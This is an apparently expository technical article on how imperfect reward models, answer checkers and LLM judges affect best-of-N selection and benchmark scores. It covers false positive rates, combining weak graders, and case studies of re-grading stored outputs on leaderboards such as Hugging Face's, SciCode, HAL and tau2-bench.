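The highest achievable preference score may also be lower, because no grader can match labels that contradict each other. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that annotators of one widely used preference dataset agreed only about 63% of the time. People also disagree when they rate correctness. In a dataset with repeated ratings from 0 to 4, Wang and colleagues found that correctness ratings of the same output differed by at least two points in 42% of cases. A reward model that learns correctness from such ratings is trained on noisy labels, even if every annotator tries to judge only whether the answer is right.

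## What happens when a reward model picks the best of many answers?

Best-of-N selection fails whenever a wrong output scores above all the correct ones, even if the reward model ranks nearly every pair correctly. Such outputs may be rare, but each extra sample is another chance to draw one. Pairwise accuracy and AUC average over all outputs, so they are a poor guide to how well a reward model selects from a large sample.

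### A grader that only accepts or rejects

Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a question are correct, and a yes-or-no grader accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader accepts 80 of the 100 correct ones and 270 of the 900 wrong ones. A user who picks at random from the 350 accepted answers has a 23% chance of getting a correct one.

Drawing more outputs doesn't help, because the ratio of correct to wrong outputs among those the grader accepts stays the same on average. The chance that 50 samples contain at least one correct output is $1-0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. But the grader accepts an average of 4 correct and 13.5 wrong outputs from those 50, and its verdicts don't distinguish between them.

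The general formula appears in work by Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, on selection with imperfect graders. If $\pi$ is the share of outputs that are correct, $T$ the share of correct outputs accepted and $F$ the false positive rate, the accuracy of an accepted output is

$$A=\frac{T\pi}{T\pi+F(1-\pi)}$$

When correct outputs are scarce, lowering $F$ improves accuracy far more than raising $T$. If the grader in the example accepted every correct output, accuracy would rise only from 23% to 27%. If it accepted 3% of wrong outputs instead of 30%, accuracy would rise to 75%.

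Youden's J doesn't reflect this difference because it weights both kinds of error equally. The original grader has a J of 0.5, and so does one that accepts 52% of correct outputs and 2% of wrong ones, but 74% of the outputs the second grader accepts are correct. The second grader requires more sampling, since it accepts one output in 14 on average, while the original accepts one in three.

Some reward models that look mediocre at pass-or-fail grading are still useful for picking the best of many answers. AceMath, for example, rejected 39.2% of correct solutions but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. If those rates held on a question where 10% of solutions were correct, 77% of the solutions it accepted would be correct. For the RLHFlow reward model, which accepted 21.6% of wrong solutions in the same test, the figure would be 26%.

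Answer checkers have the same limit. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, sampled at least 200 programs per task from each of several models and used HumanEval's original tests to accept or reject them. They then ran the accepted programs against a much larger test suite. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and many of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

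In one calculation, a correct program earned one point and a wrong program that passed the tests lost a fixed number of points. The best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even when computation was free, and it was zero for weak models with high penalties. Extra attempts go mostly to hard questions, where few outputs are correct and a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. A fixed 23% is therefore too optimistic for a whole benchmark.

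In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and manual grading of selected solutions. The gap between the two persisted at every number of samples, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

### What a graded score adds

Because a reward model gives a score, the user can set a stricter threshold than a fixed yes or no allows. Best-of-N raises the threshold automatically as N grows, because the highest score among 100 answers is usually higher than the highest among 10. On the ROC curve, a larger N moves the selection towards the left edge, where the reward model accepts almost no answers and the false positive rate is close to zero.

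The limit on accuracy therefore depends on the shape of the curve at that edge. If the curve starts at the origin with slope $s$, Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy approaches

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+(1-\pi)}$$

The slope is the ratio of $T$ to $F$ at very strict thresholds. For the yes-or-no grader, that ratio is always 0.8 to 0.3, or about 2.7. When 10% of outputs are correct, a slope of 2.7 gives a limit of 23% again, a slope of 9 gives 50%, and reaching 90% takes a slope of 81. The limit is 100% if some correct outputs score above every wrong one, and zero if the highest scores all go to wrong outputs.

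The last case can occur even when average agreement is excellent. Suppose 1% of the wrong outputs to a question score above every correct output, and the other 99% score below every correct output. Pairwise accuracy and AUC are then both 99%. Best-of-N returns a correct answer only if the sample contains at least one correct output and none of the high-scoring wrong ones. The probability of this is $0.991^N-0.891^N$. The table compares this grader with the yes-or-no grader, which picks at random if it rejects every output.

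| Outputs sampled | At least one is correct | Yes-or-no grader picks a correct one | Grader with 99% AUC picks a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 65% | 23% | 60% |
| 25 | 93% | 23% | 74% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 23% | 63% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 23% | 40% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 23% | 1% |

The grader with 99% AUC is much better than the other grader at 25 samples but far worse at 500. A developer who tested it only up to 25 samples would see accuracy rising and might reasonably expect the rise to continue.

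Dorner and colleagues prove that such extrapolation is generally impossible. Results with few samples depend mostly on the other end of the ROC curve, where the grader accepts nearly everything, and that end barely constrains the strict end. Even if the curve has no dips like those in the example and accuracy is still rising, it could stop improving or eventually become perfect, given the same early results. In one experiment, two graders selecting among a small Qwen model's answers to a school mathematics problem did equally well with few samples, but their results diverged as the number of samples grew.

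Rejection sampling is an alternative to best-of-N that draws outputs one at a time and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. In a comparison of the two, rejection sampling was more accurate for the same average amount of computation, but the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit as computation increases. Changing the selection method can't make up for a reward model that gives its highest scores to wrong answers.

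*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that how far selection falls short of optimal depends on both the grader's ROC curve and the generator's coverage, which is roughly how likely the generator is to produce good answers.

### Accuracy can fall as the sample grows

For the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark, Frick and colleagues drew random subsets of size K from the 32 saved outputs for each prompt, with K ranging from 1 to 32. They kept the output that the reward model scored highest in each subset and recorded how often it was correct. Every prompt had at least one correct output, so a perfect reward model would reach 100% at K = 32.

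The table shows average accuracy over the five benchmarks at the best K and at K = 32, for outputs from two of the four models.

| Grader | Claude 3 Haiku, best K | Claude 3 Haiku, K = 32 | Llama 3 8B, best K | Llama 3 8B, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 63.3% | 60.5% | 66.9% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62.0% | 59.2% | 54.2% | 50.2% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 58.6% | 57.0% | 60.2% | 57.0% |
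| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 56.5% | 48.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 56.5% | 46.2% | 60.8% | 58.1% |
| Starling-RM-7B | 48.6% | 37.8% | 50.8% | 47.6% |
| Always picks the longest output | 46.7% | 35.5% | 44.8% | 31.7% |

Every grader ends below its peak, but the small drops are weak evidence of a real decline, because noise alone can put a curve's peak above its last point. The K = 32 figures come from about 640 prompts per model, which gives a standard error of about two points. Noise is unlikely to explain drops of 8 to 11 points, such as those of Nemotron, InternLM2-7B and Starling on Claude's outputs. The same InternLM2 model lost under three points on Llama's outputs, so a number of answers per prompt that is safe for one generator may be harmful for another.

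On the Python problems in MBPP-Plus, many of the curves fell. InternLM2-7B peaked at 56.2% and Nemotron at 56.7%, about the same as the 56.8% peak for always picking the longest program. The longer program was usually the wrong one, so that rule probably peaked at K = 1, with only one program to pick. If so, these two reward models barely improved on picking a program at random. OffsetBias, which had the best pairwise accuracy on these problems, peaked at 81.9%.

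These reward models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones have much higher pairwise accuracy on the same outputs. That should help at small K, but it doesn't by itself show that their curves keep rising as K grows.

### How well does a benchmark score predict selection?

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, code, instruction following, factual recall, general reasoning and chat. Then 113 reward models each scored the same outputs. For each reward model, the researchers computed the benchmark results using only the output it scored highest for each prompt.

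The average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average best-of-16 result. Of the six subsets, Factuality had the strongest correlation, and Math predicted results on the mathematics and code benchmarks particularly well. The correlation was weaker for IFEval, which tests instruction following, and for PopQA, which asks about obscure facts. Results on those two also correlated less with results on the other five, so Malik and colleagues suggest that the two benchmarks depend on somewhat separate skills. A high overall score is therefore weaker evidence that a reward model will pick outputs that follow precise instructions.

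A correlation of 0.87 also doesn't mean that the benchmark can separate two good reward models. Malik and colleagues list both scores for 17 reward models they trained, including three made deliberately bad by training on reversed labels. The correlation works out to about 0.92 across all 17, but about 0.66 without those three. One reward model scored higher than another on RewardBench 2 (66.7% against 60.0%) but lower on best-of-16 (50.0% against 53.6%). The benchmark is good at ruling out poor reward models, but a developer choosing among decent ones should test them on the outputs they will have to rank.

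The choice of generator also limits how far the result generalizes. The researchers tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but too many of the 16 outputs were correct for the reward model's choice to matter much. When 15 of 16 are correct, a random choice is right 94% of the time. The 0.87 figure comes from a weaker generator with more varied outputs, so it may not hold when a reward model chooses among a strong model's answers to difficult questions.

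### Combining many weak graders

If one reward model gives its highest scores to the wrong outputs, combining it with others may correct the mistake. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which combines 33 open reward models and LLM judges. Weaver selected among 100 outputs per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The methods it was compared with include majority voting, which picks the most common final answer without a grader.

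| Selection method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU-Pro | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output, no selection | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 78.2% | 49.7% | 86.0% | 77.0% | 72.7% |
| Average score of the top ten | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
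| Perfect selector | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Using the top reward model to choose among 100 outputs gained only 4.3 points, about the same as majority voting, and almost nothing on MATH-500. Averaging the scores of ten leading reward models did worse than using the best one alone. Weaver gained 19.3 of the 23.5 points that a perfect selector would have gained, and slightly outperformed single answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which averaged 86.7%.

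Weaver improves on simple averaging by giving more weight to the more accurate graders. It first converts every score to a yes-or-no vote and discards uninformative graders. It then estimates the accuracy of the others from how often they agree, using correctness labels for only about 1% of the questions to estimate the overall share of correct outputs. If two graders' errors are independent once correctness is fixed, the share of outputs that both accept exceeds what chance would produce by

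$$\pi(1-\pi)\,J_iJ_j$$

where $J_i$ and $J_j$ are their values of Youden's J. Three graders give three such equations, enough to solve for all three values if each grader is better than chance. Weaver fits the equations for all pairs together and uses the estimated error rates to calculate the probability that each output is correct.

The yes-or-no example shows why combining graders can work so well. If 10% of outputs are correct, and a grader accepts 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, an output it accepts has a 23% chance of being correct. If three such graders with independent errors all accept an output, the chance is 68%, and if five do, it is 94%.

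Real graders often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading LLM judges were so correlated that the nine judges were worth about two independent votes. In the example, two votes give only 44%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found diminishing returns as they added graders, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver did poorly on a set of olympiad problems with very few correct outputs, as the formula for $A$ would predict.

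The result may not fully carry over to practical use. The paper describes a version that groups questions by the observed share of correct outputs, which a user without an answer key wouldn't know. Running dozens of graders on 100 outputs also takes a lot of compute, though a 400-million-parameter model trained on Weaver's combined scores kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a small fraction of the grading compute.

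The remaining gap to a perfect selector averages 4.2 points and is largest on GPQA Diamond, at 8.9. Some of it may be impossible to close because three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, so some questions may count as solvable only because one of 100 attempts guessed the right letter. If the reasoning in that attempt is nonsense, there is no good basis for a grader to select it.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

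A grader's false positive rate also depends on which model wrote the outputs. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models both at solving problems and at judging solutions without a reference answer. Each judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a yes-or-no verdict. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Both rates come from the same set of problems, which every generator had answered wrong at least once, so the gap isn't due to the two models failing on different problems.

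The judge was slightly more likely to accept correct solutions from stronger models, but not by enough to make up for accepting more of their wrong ones. Suppose half of each model's solutions are correct and the judge accepts 95% of the correct ones. Then 75% of the accepted solutions from the weaker model would be correct, but only 53% of those from the stronger one, barely above the 50% expected without a judge.

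Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can detect without solving the problem. Strong models are more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake. A separate language model found fewer surface-level errors in stronger models' solutions, which supports this explanation. Errors in the answer key may also contribute, because they account for a larger share of a strong model's recorded mistakes.

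Weak and medium-strength models therefore gained the most from selection. On 181 fairly easy problems, selecting answers with GPT-4o's verdicts reduced the accuracy gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. For the strongest generators, selection added at most about 10 points at any difficulty level, and replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o made little difference.

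Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models have a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted is consistent with this. They measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while the other study measures the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time, and the tests accept all its correct programs and 5% of its wrong ones. Then 17% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept all its correct programs and 20% of its wrong ones, only 2% of its accepted programs are wrong, even though each wrong program is four times as likely to pass.

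Zhou and colleagues used prompted language models as judges, not reward models, so the size of the effect may differ for reward models.

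## What changes when stored outputs are graded again?

A new grader can change many individual results while barely changing the average score, because changes from pass to fail offset changes from fail to pass. The ranking of models usually stays the same if the old grader made similar errors on all of them. It can change a lot if the old grader marked one model's correct answers wrong more often than another's, or never graded some of those answers.

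To re-grade stored outputs, a researcher runs a different grader, or a new version of the old one, on them and compares the two results for each output. The outputs stay the same, so any difference comes from the grading.

### Counting flips

Suppose the old grader passes 600 of 1,000 saved outputs and the new one passes 620.

| | New grader passes | New grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader passes | 550 | 50 | 600 |
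| Old grader fails | 70 | 330 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The score rises by 2 points, but 120 outputs, or 12%, have a different result. The score would have risen by the same amount if only 20 outputs had changed, all from fail to pass. That would suggest that the new grader can parse a few more answer formats. But 120 changes, some in each direction, suggest that at least one of the graders makes many mistakes. People have to examine the changed outputs to find out which.

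Grading saved outputs again also avoids the noise from generating new ones. If the researcher graded new outputs instead, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 2.2 points, so a rise of 2 points could easily be luck. With saved outputs, the rise is exact for this set. As an estimate for other questions, it has a standard error of about 1.1 points if the flips are independent.

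When the set has several outputs per prompt, their grades often don't flip independently. Correcting one reference answer can flip the grades of all eight outputs for that prompt, so the 70 new passes might come from only nine prompts. Counting the flips per prompt would show this.

### How error rates change a score

Collot and colleagues' formula for the observed pass rate $p$ comes from adding up the correct and wrong outputs that the grader accepts. With $x$ for the true pass rate, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, it is

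$$p = x(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-x)\,\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + J\,x$$

If a grader accepts 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 20% of correct ones, three models with true pass rates of 30%, 60% and 90% appear to score 45%, 60% and 75%. A researcher who knows the error rates can reverse the distortion by solving for $x$:

$$x = \frac{p-\text{FPR}}{J}$$

For the best model, this gives (0.75 − 0.30) / 0.5, or 90%. But dividing by J also magnifies uncertainty, so a margin of 2 points on the observed rate becomes 4 points on the corrected one. Mistakes in the estimated error rates can matter too, especially for weak models. If the researcher estimated that the grader accepts 25% of wrong outputs when it actually accepts 30%, the corrected rate would be 91% instead of 90% for the best model, but 36% instead of 30% for the weakest.

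The formula also predicts which models gain most when a better checker replaces a worse one. Suppose the old checker rejects 20% of correct answers, the new one rejects 5%, and neither accepts wrong answers. A model's score then rises by $0.15x$, where $x$ is its true accuracy. That is 4.5 points for a model that is right 30% of the time and 13.5 points for one that is right 90% of the time. Stronger models therefore gain more even if the old checker rejected the same share of every model's correct answers.

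Apart from chance, a grader with the same error rates for every model can't reverse their order, as long as J is positive. With different error rates, it can:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are really correct | 70% | 60% |
| Correct outputs rejected | 25% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 2% | 2% |
| Observed pass rate | 53.1% | 57.8% |

Model A is 10 points better than Model B but appears almost 5 points worse, perhaps because it writes its answers in a format the checker often can't parse. Correcting both scores with the same average error rates would still leave Model B ahead. The researcher needs separate error rates for each model, which means labelling a sample of each model's outputs.

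### Hugging Face's leaderboard

Hugging Face did something similar when it replaced the mathematics checker on a public leaderboard with Math-Verify. It re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. On average, models solved 61 more of the 1,324 problems and gained 4.66 points.

The old checker's errors affected some model families more than others, which the average doesn't show. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, mainly because those models put their final answers in a box that the old checker couldn't read. If no answers went from pass to fail, the old checker had rejected over half of the Qwen answers that Math-Verify accepted, and almost two thirds of the DeepSeek answers that Math-Verify accepted.

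Users had already noticed a problem. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes passed on a comment that the model's raw answers were right but had all counted as invalid. The leaderboard's staff replied that such models didn't follow the format of the worked examples in the prompt. The old score therefore measured both mathematics and format-following, which is defensible, but readers of a mathematics ranking would expect it to measure only mathematics.

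The new checker reshuffled the top 20 in mathematics and put Nvidia's AceMath models at the top. In the overall ranking, which combines several tests, the first four places stayed the same, but many models lower down rose by 200 places or more. Scores rose most in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), where answers are often sets or matrices.

Hugging Face published only net changes, not the number of passes that became fails, and didn't say in its announcement whether it graded saved outputs or ran the models again. Sampling noise couldn't double or triple the scores of whole families of models, so there is strong evidence that the old checker was unfair to them. Small changes in rank are less certain.

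### SciCode: better tests or better instructions?

Benchmark repairs often change the questions as well as the grading, and re-grading stored outputs can separate the two effects. In *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited SciCode, a test of research-level scientific programming. Each main problem has several subproblems, and a model gets credit for the main problem only if it passes all of them.

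They dropped one of the 65 problems because its specification didn't determine a unique answer. In the other 64, they found 262 defects, 192 of which could make the benchmark reject a correct solution. Some defects were in the tests, such as a numerical tolerance tighter than ordinary computer arithmetic allows. Others were in the instructions. For example, one problem didn't specify the sign of a matrix column, although the tests accepted only one.

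After the repairs, Hu and colleagues ran twelve models again. The models' subproblem scores rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. To find out how much of this rise came from the grading, the researchers also ran the corrected tests on the original, unmodified programs of six models. The table gives the number passed, out of 287 subproblems and 64 main problems.

| Model | Subproblems, old tests | Same programs, new tests | New programs, new tests and instructions | Main problems, old tests | Same programs, new tests | New programs, new tests and instructions |
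|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 160 | 200 | 273 | 13 | 25 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 165 | 196 | 279 | 11 | 24 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 152 | 175 | 265 | 16 | 20 | 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 144 | 168 | 242 | 10 | 19 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 144 | 167 | – | 11 | 21 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 130 | 160 | – | 6 | 19 | – |

For the four models with complete results, the new tests alone account for 20% to 35% of the gain on subproblems. The rest comes from clearer instructions and from sampling new programs, and the experiment can't separate those two causes. Re-grading can't show how a model would have responded to an instruction it never saw.

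The new tests also changed the order of the models. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most main problems under the old tests, but with the same programs it came fourth of the six under the new ones. A difference of a few problems out of 64 is weak evidence about which model is better, but sampling can't explain this change in order because the programs were identical. Sampling could explain part of the change between the two sets of runs, in which Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth of twelve on main problems. Most of those scores come from a single run.

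All-or-nothing scoring magnifies grading errors because one wrongly failed subproblem is enough to fail the whole problem. Regrading the stored outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview raised its count of solved subproblems by 30, an increase of less than a quarter, but more than tripled its count of solved main problems.

Some results changed from pass to fail. The repairs changed the inputs or outputs of the required function in 16 subproblems, so programs written for the old version could fail for that reason alone. This accounted for 18 of these changes across the models. Without those subproblems, each model gained between 24 and 42 passes. Up to six other passes per model became fails because the new tests enforce conventions that the old instructions hadn't stated. The re-graded scores are therefore probably a little too low.

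The installed software libraries can also affect the grade. Hu and colleagues ran every program with library versions from 2024 and again with current ones, and counted a pass in either run. For each of the four models they list, seven to nine subproblems passed only with the current set. Most of these belonged to one problem whose code imports a plotting library that the 2024 set lacked, so every program for it had failed there before it could be tested.

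### Outputs that were never graded

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents (models that use tools over many steps). The main error wasn't a wrong verdict. In one HAL test, the agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer, and a checker compares the final state of a database with the expected one.

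HAL ran nine models in two scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. The Tool-Calling scaffold was written for this test, and the Generalist scaffold was written for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks that involve reading or changing the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower, so its general design seemed to hurt performance.

The checker ran only after the conversation formally ended, either because the agent used a particular tool or because the simulated customer sent a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and exited before either happened, and HAL stored a score of zero. The checker graded 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's. If the same fraction applies to the 41 tasks, a published score of 30% could mean a true score anywhere from 30% to 79%.

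Because HAL had published the records, Liu could replay the agents' actions and apply the original rule to the missing conversations. The Generalist's average rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap closed. The Tool-Calling scores below are also re-graded, but re-grading changed them by at most 2.5 points.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
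| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

Re-grading raised the Generalist's scores by 7 to 20 points, depending on the model, so the missing grades had also distorted comparisons between models. Re-grading reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings among the 27 runs. But each model has only one or two runs, so the small remaining gaps between the scaffolds are uncertain.

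Most of the recovered passes are weak evidence that the agent succeeded, because they come from tasks that only require reading the database. On these tasks, the rule passes any conversation that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing. The comparison between the scaffolds is still fair because the same rule applies to both. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's pass rate rose from 28% to 33%, and all 23 newly passed conversations contain the required change.

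Many of the saved records also listed actions the agent hadn't taken. To compute the expected result, the checker replayed the correct actions in the same environment, which added them to the agent's list. Liu found the checker's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. Re-grading these records unchanged would have credited agents with the checker's work. Among records whose correct solution has at least two actions, replaying the saved list reproduced the original result 70% of the time, and removing the checker's actions raised this to 92%.

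HAL's maintainers reproduced the errors within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard. They left the archived scores unchanged.

### Three new versions of a checker

Liu also tested τ²-bench, a related benchmark for customer-service agents. Its developers provide a command that re-grades saved conversations with newer code. The results varied greatly across the three subjects Liu examined.

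The developers had announced that nearly all changes to banking scores would be upward. In Liu's re-grade of paired conversations, no pass became a fail. Even so, the new version reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

A new release changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Its changelog listed the task fixes but included no warning about comparing old and new scores. Regrading the 800 conversations in four older files changed 77 results, or almost 10%, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

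The telecom results were wrong. The command uses the agent's name to determine how to rebuild the test environment, and it didn't recognise the name in four of the files. It rebuilt the environment for those files without the simulated user's tools, so every replayed call to those tools returned a "not found" message. The command issued warnings but still produced scores. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, with the largest drop from 99% to 17%. A similar file with a recognised name kept its original score, which is good evidence for Liu's explanation.

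### Rules first, then a language model

Sending only a rule-based checker's rejections to a language model decides in advance which flips can occur.

In *StudyBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) regraded 6,720 stored answers from Qwen3-8B, which had attempted each of 280 physics olympiad subproblems 24 times. The second grader, a DeepSeek model, received the problem, the reference solution and Qwen3-8B's solution.

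| | Model accepts | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rules accept | 739 | 0 (assumed) |
| Rules reject | 1,753 | 4,228 |

Adding the language model raised the pass rate from 11.0% to 37.1%. The answers that newly passed were mostly equations, intervals, numbers, ordered lists and short phrases. The two graders almost always agreed on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

Chen and colleagues assumed the zero in the table, since they never sent the 739 accepted answers to the language model. The 100% precision they report for the rules and the 73.9% agreement between the graders both depend on this assumption. It is plausible for simple answers, but when Aggarwal and colleagues had people examine disagreements over complicated answers, Math-Verify had often accepted a wrong answer.

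Chen and colleagues also report that the rules recognise only 29.7% of correct answers. This assumes that every answer the language model accepted was correct. If the model instead accepted all correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, about 1,283 of the 5,981 answers sent to it would be correct. The true pass rate would then be 30%, which is 7 points lower than reported. The rules would recognise 37% of correct answers, so they would still look much too strict.

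Language models sometimes accept answers they should reject. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) graded the same answers with two rule-based scripts, with Math-Verify, and with OpenAI's o3. o3 gave credit for a set that was only partly correct, while the strictest script rejected "f(x) = 2x" because the model had put it in a box. In a cascade like StudyBench's, sending the language model a random sample of the answers that the rules accepted would test the assumption that the rules never accept a wrong answer, and would take little extra compute.

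### Re-grading with a reward model

A reward model gives each output a score, so the researcher must choose a passing threshold before counting how many verdicts flip between pass and fail. If the chosen threshold makes the overall pass rate match the checker's, the net change in pass rate is always zero, however often the two graders disagree on individual outputs.

The table applies the error rates from *Noise-corrected GRPO* to 1,000 outputs, of which a perfect checker passes 600.

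| Reward model | Passes that become fails | Fails that become passes | New pass rate | Results that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 235 | 8 | 37% | 24% |
| RLHFlow-Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 194 | 86 | 49% | 28% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, code | 140 | 212 | 67% | 35% |

Of the three graders, the code model changes the most individual results but changes the pass rate the least. A reader who saw only the pass rates would therefore choose it, even though it is the worst of the three.

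Pairwise accuracy doesn't need a pass line, but it gives no pass rate and can't use prompts on which the outputs all passed or all failed. Best-of-N selection from saved outputs also needs only a ranking. For instance, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) re-ranked 32 saved solutions to each of 512 questions with progressively worse graders.

The largest studies to apply reward models and answer keys to the same saved outputs are by Frick and colleagues and by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. Both mainly report ranking and selection accuracy. These figures are useful for choosing among outputs, but a developer can't use them to determine how many results would change if a reward model replaced the checker in a pass-or-fail benchmark.

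Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, come closer to that comparison, although they use an LLM judge instead of a reward model. They saved 777 spreadsheets produced by three models, then graded each with a program that compares its cells with an expert's version. The judge then graded the same files from 0 to 4 using criteria written for each task.

The judge's error rate depended on the score required to pass. When that score was 3.5, the judge passed 29.5% of the 312 spreadsheets with fewer than 80% of target cells correct. When it was 4, the judge passed only 9.0% of them, but also only 63.4% of the spreadsheets with at least 95% of target cells correct. The cell checker passed even fewer of the latter, 57.4%, because it required every target cell to match and almost all other cells to stay unchanged.

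Some of the checker's rejections were doubtful. One task was to replace fixed numbers that should have been formulas. A model replaced 0.053 with a link to a cell containing the same value, and the checker counted the link as an error. Hasanbeig and colleagues also found mistakes in some of the expert spreadsheets, so not every disagreement counts against the judge.

### Grading the same output again with the same grader

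A language model used as a grader can give the same output different verdicts on different occasions, so some verdicts would flip even if nothing had changed. Researchers need to measure this variation before attributing flips to a new grader.

Hasanbeig and colleagues graded 242 of the spreadsheets three times under each of four lists of criteria. For each list, the three average grades were within 0.9 points of one another on a 100-point scale, but 6.2% to 9.5% of the spreadsheets didn't get the same pass-or-fail verdict all three times. When three verdicts aren't unanimous, two of the three pairs disagree, so two gradings would differ on average on about 4% to 6% of the spreadsheets. If replacing a judge changes 5% of the verdicts, the new judge may therefore be no different from the old one.

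Part of this instability came from the files the judge read, because the models had saved their spreadsheets without computed values. With those files, the three RubricCraft lists produced flips on 14.5% to 16.5% of outputs. In one case, the judge read an old gross profit figure as the model's result and gave 1.6 out of 4, but in two other gradings it worked out the formulas and gave full marks. Recalculating the spreadsheets before grading roughly halved the flips.

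Variation of this size matters most when judging a single piece of work. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models wrote, graded and revised data science projects. When the same model graded the same final project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average. The second revision raised scores by an average of 5 points, so a typical improvement in one project is hard to tell from noise. The average over all 147 runs is much more reliable.

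Averaging doesn't remove an error that is always in the same direction. Alexander also found that models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than other models did. If each project were graded by another model instead of the one that wrote it, the average score would drop by about that much, no matter how many projects were graded.

Random variation in a judge's verdicts mostly averages out in rankings of models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran the same version of an LLM judge ten times on benchmarks with roughly 500 to 800 prompts. Individual verdicts changed, but no model switched between beating and losing to the baseline, and the top model stayed first with all four judges tested. With the main judge, one pair in the middle of the ranking swapped places in 4 of the 10 runs.

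Replacing the judge can shift scores without changing the ranking of models much. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, a second panel of judges graded 17,950 saved responses. The median score fell from 0.714 to 0.666, but no model moved more than two places. *Omni2Web* (2026), a test of website building, replaced its original judge with each of two others on 300 fixed examples. The average differences in score were 5.2 and 2.1 points, and the same model stayed first.

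Correcting a dataset's labels can also change how systems rank. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), researchers re-scored the saved predictions of 45 systems using a revised version of TACRED, a dataset for identifying relationships in text. The order changed for 88 of the 990 pairs of systems. All 88 pairs were statistically tied, and 40 were within half a point of each other.

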